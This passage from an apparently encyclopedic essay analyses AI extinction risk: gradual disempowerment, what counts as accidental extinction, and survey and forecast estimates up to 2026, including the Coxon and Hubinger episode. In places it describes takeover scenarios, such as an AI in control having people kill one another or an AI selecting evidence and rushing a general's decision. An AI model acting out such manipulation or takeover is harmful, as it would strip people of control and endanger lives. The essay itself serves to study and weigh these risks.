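This could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may likewise fear falling behind rivals that rely less on people. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look like a success. Some remedies could also make people more dependent. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on a state that no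 longer needed anything from them.

The obvious objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the harm but omitting feedback that might stop it. People who lose their livelihoods can organise, and politicians can win votes by promising to help them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect rich companies to influence governments and public opinion, and AI-equipped police to prevent unrest. Their argument is more convincing for a late stage than for an early one, when people would still hold most of the power.

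Resistance could stop gradual disempowerment, but it could also start one of the wars described above. Jedlička thinks major conflict could begin before the most advanced AI exists, because people act on what they think is coming. A country might attack first if it believed its rival was about to gain overwhelming power from AI, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

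### From powerlessness to extinction

The 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* argues that people who leave decisions to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to make them. It predicts that life will become poorer but adds that "the human species will survive such losses". That seems right if people lose only their skills.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that permanent, worldwide disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", because people need substantial resources and might no longer be able to get them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford what they need to survive.

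But people who can't afford food in a market can still grow it if they have land. To starve everyone, the machine economy would have to take or ruin all the land that could support people, including land of little use to machines, without anyone setting aside even a small reserve. This is possible if the economy keeps growing, but it requires much more than mass unemployment.

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that time could do the rest. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an AI in control would be in no hurry and wouldn't need advanced weapons. It could order some people to kill others, and past genocides show how much killing people can do with simple tools. Suppose the chance that a powerless humanity dies out is *h* each year. The chance that it survives *t* years is

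(1 − h)^t

If *h*, the yearly risk of extinction, is 0.1%, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. By the same formula, a free humanity facing a constant risk would also eventually die out. Long-term survival therefore depends on whether the risk falls. People who control their future can try to reduce it, while powerless people depend on what the machines do. If the machines reliably looked after them, the risk might still be tiny.

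### What counts as an accident

RAND disagrees with the sources above about whether extinction could happen by accident. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the scenarios his team studied "could happen by accident". In a passage of RAND's report quoted by The Sociable, the team says extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Critch and Tsimerman, by contrast, include a class for unintentional omnicide.

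Critch and Tsimerman disagree with RAND partly over what counts as intentional. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal idea of *transferred intent*. If someone tries to murder one person and kills a crowd, Critch and Tsimerman count all the deaths as intentional. They also count all the deaths in a war as intentional, even if its leaders meant to kill only some people. RAND asks whether anyone wanted *extinction*.

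| Case | Does anyone seek extinction? (RAND) | Does anyone intend to kill? (Critch and Tsimerman) |
|---|---|---|
| A group releases a disease to kill everyone | Yes | Yes |
| A war against one country ends up killing everyone | No | Yes |
| Industry run by machines takes all the farmland and everyone starves | No | No |

If RAND's claim is right, neither the war nor the starvation is a plausible route to extinction. Critch and Tsimerman would call only the starvation unintentional. Maas and colleagues use "accidental" even more narrowly, to mean nuclear escalation without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch. They would call an attack *inadvertent* if a leader ordered it because of false information.

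The evidence mostly favours RAND on the war, because nobody would be trying to find the survivors. In the starvation case, RAND argues that nobody could unintentionally make enough potent greenhouse gas to cause extinction, because the project would have to be hidden from people. But this assumes that people could stop the project if they found out. If machines already ran industry and people had no say, there would be no need to hide the gas, which could be a waste product.

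RAND examined attacks on a world that people still run, whereas in Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional extinction, the deadly stage comes after people have lost power. They could therefore both be right. Accidental extinction looks implausible as long as people can interrupt what is killing them, and much less so once they can't. Vermeer also finds it plausible that someone could unintentionally create an AI with the aim and the means to kill everyone, in which case the AI would kill deliberately even though no one had meant to create it.

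### Whether the AI caused it

If a person gave the order, it may seem unfair to blame the AI. It depends partly on whether the disaster would have happened anyway. Vermeer points out that people "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". Suppose the chance of a particular catastrophe is 1% without AI and 1.5% with it, both invented figures. If AI only adds to the danger, the share of the risk that is due to AI is

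(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.33

So if the catastrophe happened, there would be about a one-in-three chance that AI had made the difference.

Something can cause an outcome without being responsible for it. If a group chose to kill everyone and used AI to design the weapon, people would have killed humanity with AI's help. Saying "the AI did it" would be misleading because it leaves out the people who chose the goal. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

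It is harder to tell who made the decision when a general approves a machine's recommendation. If the general had time to check the evidence and could reject the advice, the decision was human. But if an AI had selected the evidence, left out the safer options and allowed two minutes for a reply, the general's approval would be weak evidence that a human had decided. In gradual disempowerment, there might be no decisive order, only millions of choices to buy or use AI. We could then say that AI caused the result in the sense that cars caused suburbs, without implying that any AI planned it.

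If people used an algorithm to end humanity and couldn't have done it otherwise, the claim that an algorithm can't end humanity would be wrong, even if a person gave the order. A sceptic who says "people are the danger, not AI" may agree with every fact in the case and disagree only about whom to blame. Whether the danger comes from the user or the AI still matters for prevention, because an AI that always obeyed its user would be less likely to pursue its own goals but would also carry out a murderer's instructions.

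## Estimates of the probability, and what they measure

Estimates of the chance that AI ends humanity cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01%, Hinton at 10–20%, Yudkowsky at over 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. Amodei is listed at 10–25%, for example, but according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the 25% he gave in 2025 was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that billions of people survive.

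### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

The study that best separates the two outcomes is the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, wrote forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and, separately, how likely it was to cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). Hadshar gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

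| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives the implied chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill practically everyone. By 2100 it is

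superforecasters: 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%

AI experts: 3 / 12 = 25%

The experts thought an AI catastrophe was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the two groups roughly agreed on how likely a catastrophe would be to cause extinction, and both expected most catastrophes to leave survivors. So their disagreement about extinction was mostly about whether AI would ever cause a catastrophe.

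The superforecasters' answers about other dangers give much lower ratios:

| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural diseases | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but about a tenth as likely to end in extinction if it happened. That fits the argument that the harm from a bomb or a virus stops at some point, while an AI might keep hunting for survivors.

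The 18% and 25% are only rough, though. The forecaster with the median answer on catastrophe may not have given the median answer on extinction, so the ratio of the medians need not match what any one person believed. The ratio is also unstable, falling to 4% with the superforecasters' answers for 2050. Above all, it summarises opinions held in 2022, and there is no set of AI catastrophes from which to count how many led to extinction.

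### How the forecasters have done so far

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. In both groups, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the experts, only five people, put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the experts as a whole. Better forecasters may worry less, but the superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

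Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the 172 questions. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

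Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. These results therefore give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction to the other group's 0.38%.

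It does give some reason to think both figures are low. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) existed by 2070. AGI here meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or something equally transformative. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The later question didn't specify AI as the cause, which may explain a little of the rise. But if the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, and thought faster improvement meant more danger, their original numbers were too low by their own reasoning. The forecasters could still have been too pessimistic about what a powerful AI would do.

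### The survey of 2,778 researchers

A more widely quoted figure, 5%, comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 2,778 replies from researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one of three versions:

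| Cause given in the question | Deadline | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

News headlines reported the survey's 5% median as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. But the question asked about extinction or disempowerment, so someone certain that people will live comfortably under machines they can't overrule might answer 100% without expecting anyone to die. A person's estimate for extinction alone can't be higher than their estimate for either outcome, so the survey shows only that the median for extinction would have been 5% or less.

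Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI could bring about these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median in the middle row is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a much larger discrepancy in research by the tournament's organisers, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

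The means are about three times the medians in two of the rows because a minority gave very high answers. In a related question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part. The invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting worried people in particular, and checks found no sign of a large bias. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make researchers good at predicting wars, politics or the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In a newer report, AI Impacts sums up the views of 1,580 researchers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

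### Forecasts from 2026

The tournament and the 2023 survey are now historical records, because both predate AI agents that could work for a day or attack a company. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that it surveys regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. This time AGI meant AI that could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost. Assuming AGI arrived, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

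A few weeks later, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe, using the tournament's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible worlds:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow world, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then, which would require robots to improve enormously in about three years. The figures in each column assume that its world comes about, so an overall forecast would also have to account for how likely each world is. Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% of 2022, but the panel's members aren't the tournament's experts, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone has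 become less worried.

These are also forecasts of catastrophe, which most people might survive. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the experts' answers in 2022 implied, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 0.5% in the slow world and 2.5% in the rapid one. Some panel members doubted that harm would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

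The forecasters thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction but much more likely to cause a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the causes.

### Coxon, Hubinger and their critics

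Such estimates reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

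Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also said the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems start improving AI systems. Because his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built, it is consistent with low risk from the models of 2026. Pointing out that today's chatbots couldn't kill everyone therefore doesn't refute it.

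Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, calls his figure close to the 10% that researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey for losing control of AI. The numbers are close, but that question included disempowerment and had no deadline. One way to compare estimates with different deadlines is to ask what constant yearly risk would add up to each. For a probability *P* over *t* years, it is

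yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t)

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 78 years | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 78 years | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |

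On this measure, Hubinger's estimate is at least 20 times the researchers' and at least 200 times the superforecasters'. None of these people expects the risk to be constant, and Hubinger presumably thinks the next decade is unusually dangerous. But the table shows that his estimate is much higher than those in the surveys that seem to support it.

Other insiders were less precise. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The words in brackets extend the claim beyond extinction. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die". This claim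 is weaker than Hubinger's because it is conditional and covers only most people.

Several journalists found Coxon's warning too vague to be useful. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he named no project to stop, no law to pass and no occasion on which managers had ignored a danger. She quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg, who observed that he had revealed nothing about the companies that wasn't already public. These are fair criticisms of Coxon as a whistleblower, but they matter less for estimating the probability, because a company can build something deadly without breaking any rules. Still, because his post gives so few specifics, it is good evidence that people inside the companies are afraid but very little evidence about whether they are right.

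Others suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That charge is implausible in Coxon's case. He had worked there for only four months and left before he owned any of its shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product would be unlikely to help it sell shares.

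Part of the shock came from how people interpret a figure like 10%. Axios explains that people inside an AI company may use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Hubinger's number is less reliable than an airline's crash rate would be because it isn't based on counting past events, but the true risk could be higher or lower.

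### What pollsters asked the public

Polls of the public are even harder to compare, because pollsters often don't ask for a probability. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents could agree with that without thinking extinction likely. YouGov has also asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, but people can be very concerned about something they think is improbable.

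A 2023 survey of Americans came closer to asking about likelihood. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to more than 100%, so at least one person in twenty agreed with both. Both can be true, since people might use an AI they control to kill everyone, but the overlap suggests that some respondents were expressing a mood.

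The Forecasting Research Institute's panel results also suggest that people who agree with an alarming statement may give quite a low probability when asked for one. In 2026, the panel's members of the public gave only a 35% chance to an AI disaster that killed 50 people or cost 100 billion dollars by 2050, far less than the experts did. This is hard to reconcile with nearly half of Americans thinking extinction likely, even allowing for the different samples and dates.

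People's estimates can also change quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event. Soares presented the case from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin raised objections. The 89 people who answered both times were asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose by six points. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from wide bands and the median moved from one band to the next. Among the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

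### Why the numbers differ

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which helps explain why its estimates started so high. Experts also select themselves, since people who think AI might kill everyone have more reason to spend a career on the problem than people who find the idea silly. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection can also lower estimates among AI developers, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to work on building it.

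Exposure to different arguments doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

The method of calculation matters as well. Carlsmith multiplied six premises, and every extra premise below 100% lowers the total. A person who instead lists separate routes to extinction, such as a takeover, an engineered disease and gradual starvation, and combines them will find that each extra route raises it. Both methods are valid if the inputs are right, but the reluctance to give extreme numbers that Carlsmith worried about pushes the two totals in opposite directions:

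| Method | With extreme inputs | With more cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises, all necessary | 0.99^6 ≈ 94% | 0.9^6 ≈ 53% |
| Ten independent routes, any one sufficient | 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1% | 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% |

In the first row, giving each premise 90% when 99% would be right cuts the total by almost half. In the second, giving each route 1% when 0.1% would be right makes the total ten times too high. A low total from a long chain of premises and a high total from a long list of routes both deserve some suspicion.

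### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have records of millions of crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no tested theory from which to calculate its probability. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing them as numbers makes them look more precise than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments should give people better reasons than these estimates before restricting their freedom.

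Much of the evidence gives reason to doubt these estimates. Wording changes the answers, accuracy on short-term questions doesn't predict views about extinction, and time will do little to show which forecasters are right. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and survival is only weak evidence against the higher ones. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within a decade a 10% chance and another gives it no chance. The first has then given survival a 90% chance and the second 100%, so if humanity survives the decade, an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by only 53 to 47.

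The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and any decision assumes something about the probability. Suppose a precaution costs 100 billion dollars and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that a government values each of the 8.2 billion people alive at a million dollars. These are invented figures. The precaution is worth its cost if the risk *P* satisfies

P × 0.1 × 8.2 billion × $1 million > $100 billion

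that is, if *P* is above about 0.012%. A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were lower than that. LeCun's estimate is just below this line, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about thirty times above it. Refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the tenth is also a guess, and that a precaution might create its own dangers, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few hands. With enough lives at stake, the same arithmetic would also justify spending heavily to prevent almost any imaginable catastrophe. The reply therefore shows that policy has to rest on assumptions about the risk, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more trustworthy.

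How much this matters depends on the policy. The precaution in the example is worth its cost at both 0.38% and 10%, so a government could adopt it without deciding whether the superforecasters or Hubinger are closer to the truth. But suppose a worldwide ban on advanced AI halved the risk and cost 100 trillion dollars in lost growth. Its benefits would be worth about 410 trillion dollars at a risk of 10%, but only about 16 trillion at 0.38%. The decision would then depend on which estimate is closer to the truth, and nobody knows how to check that.
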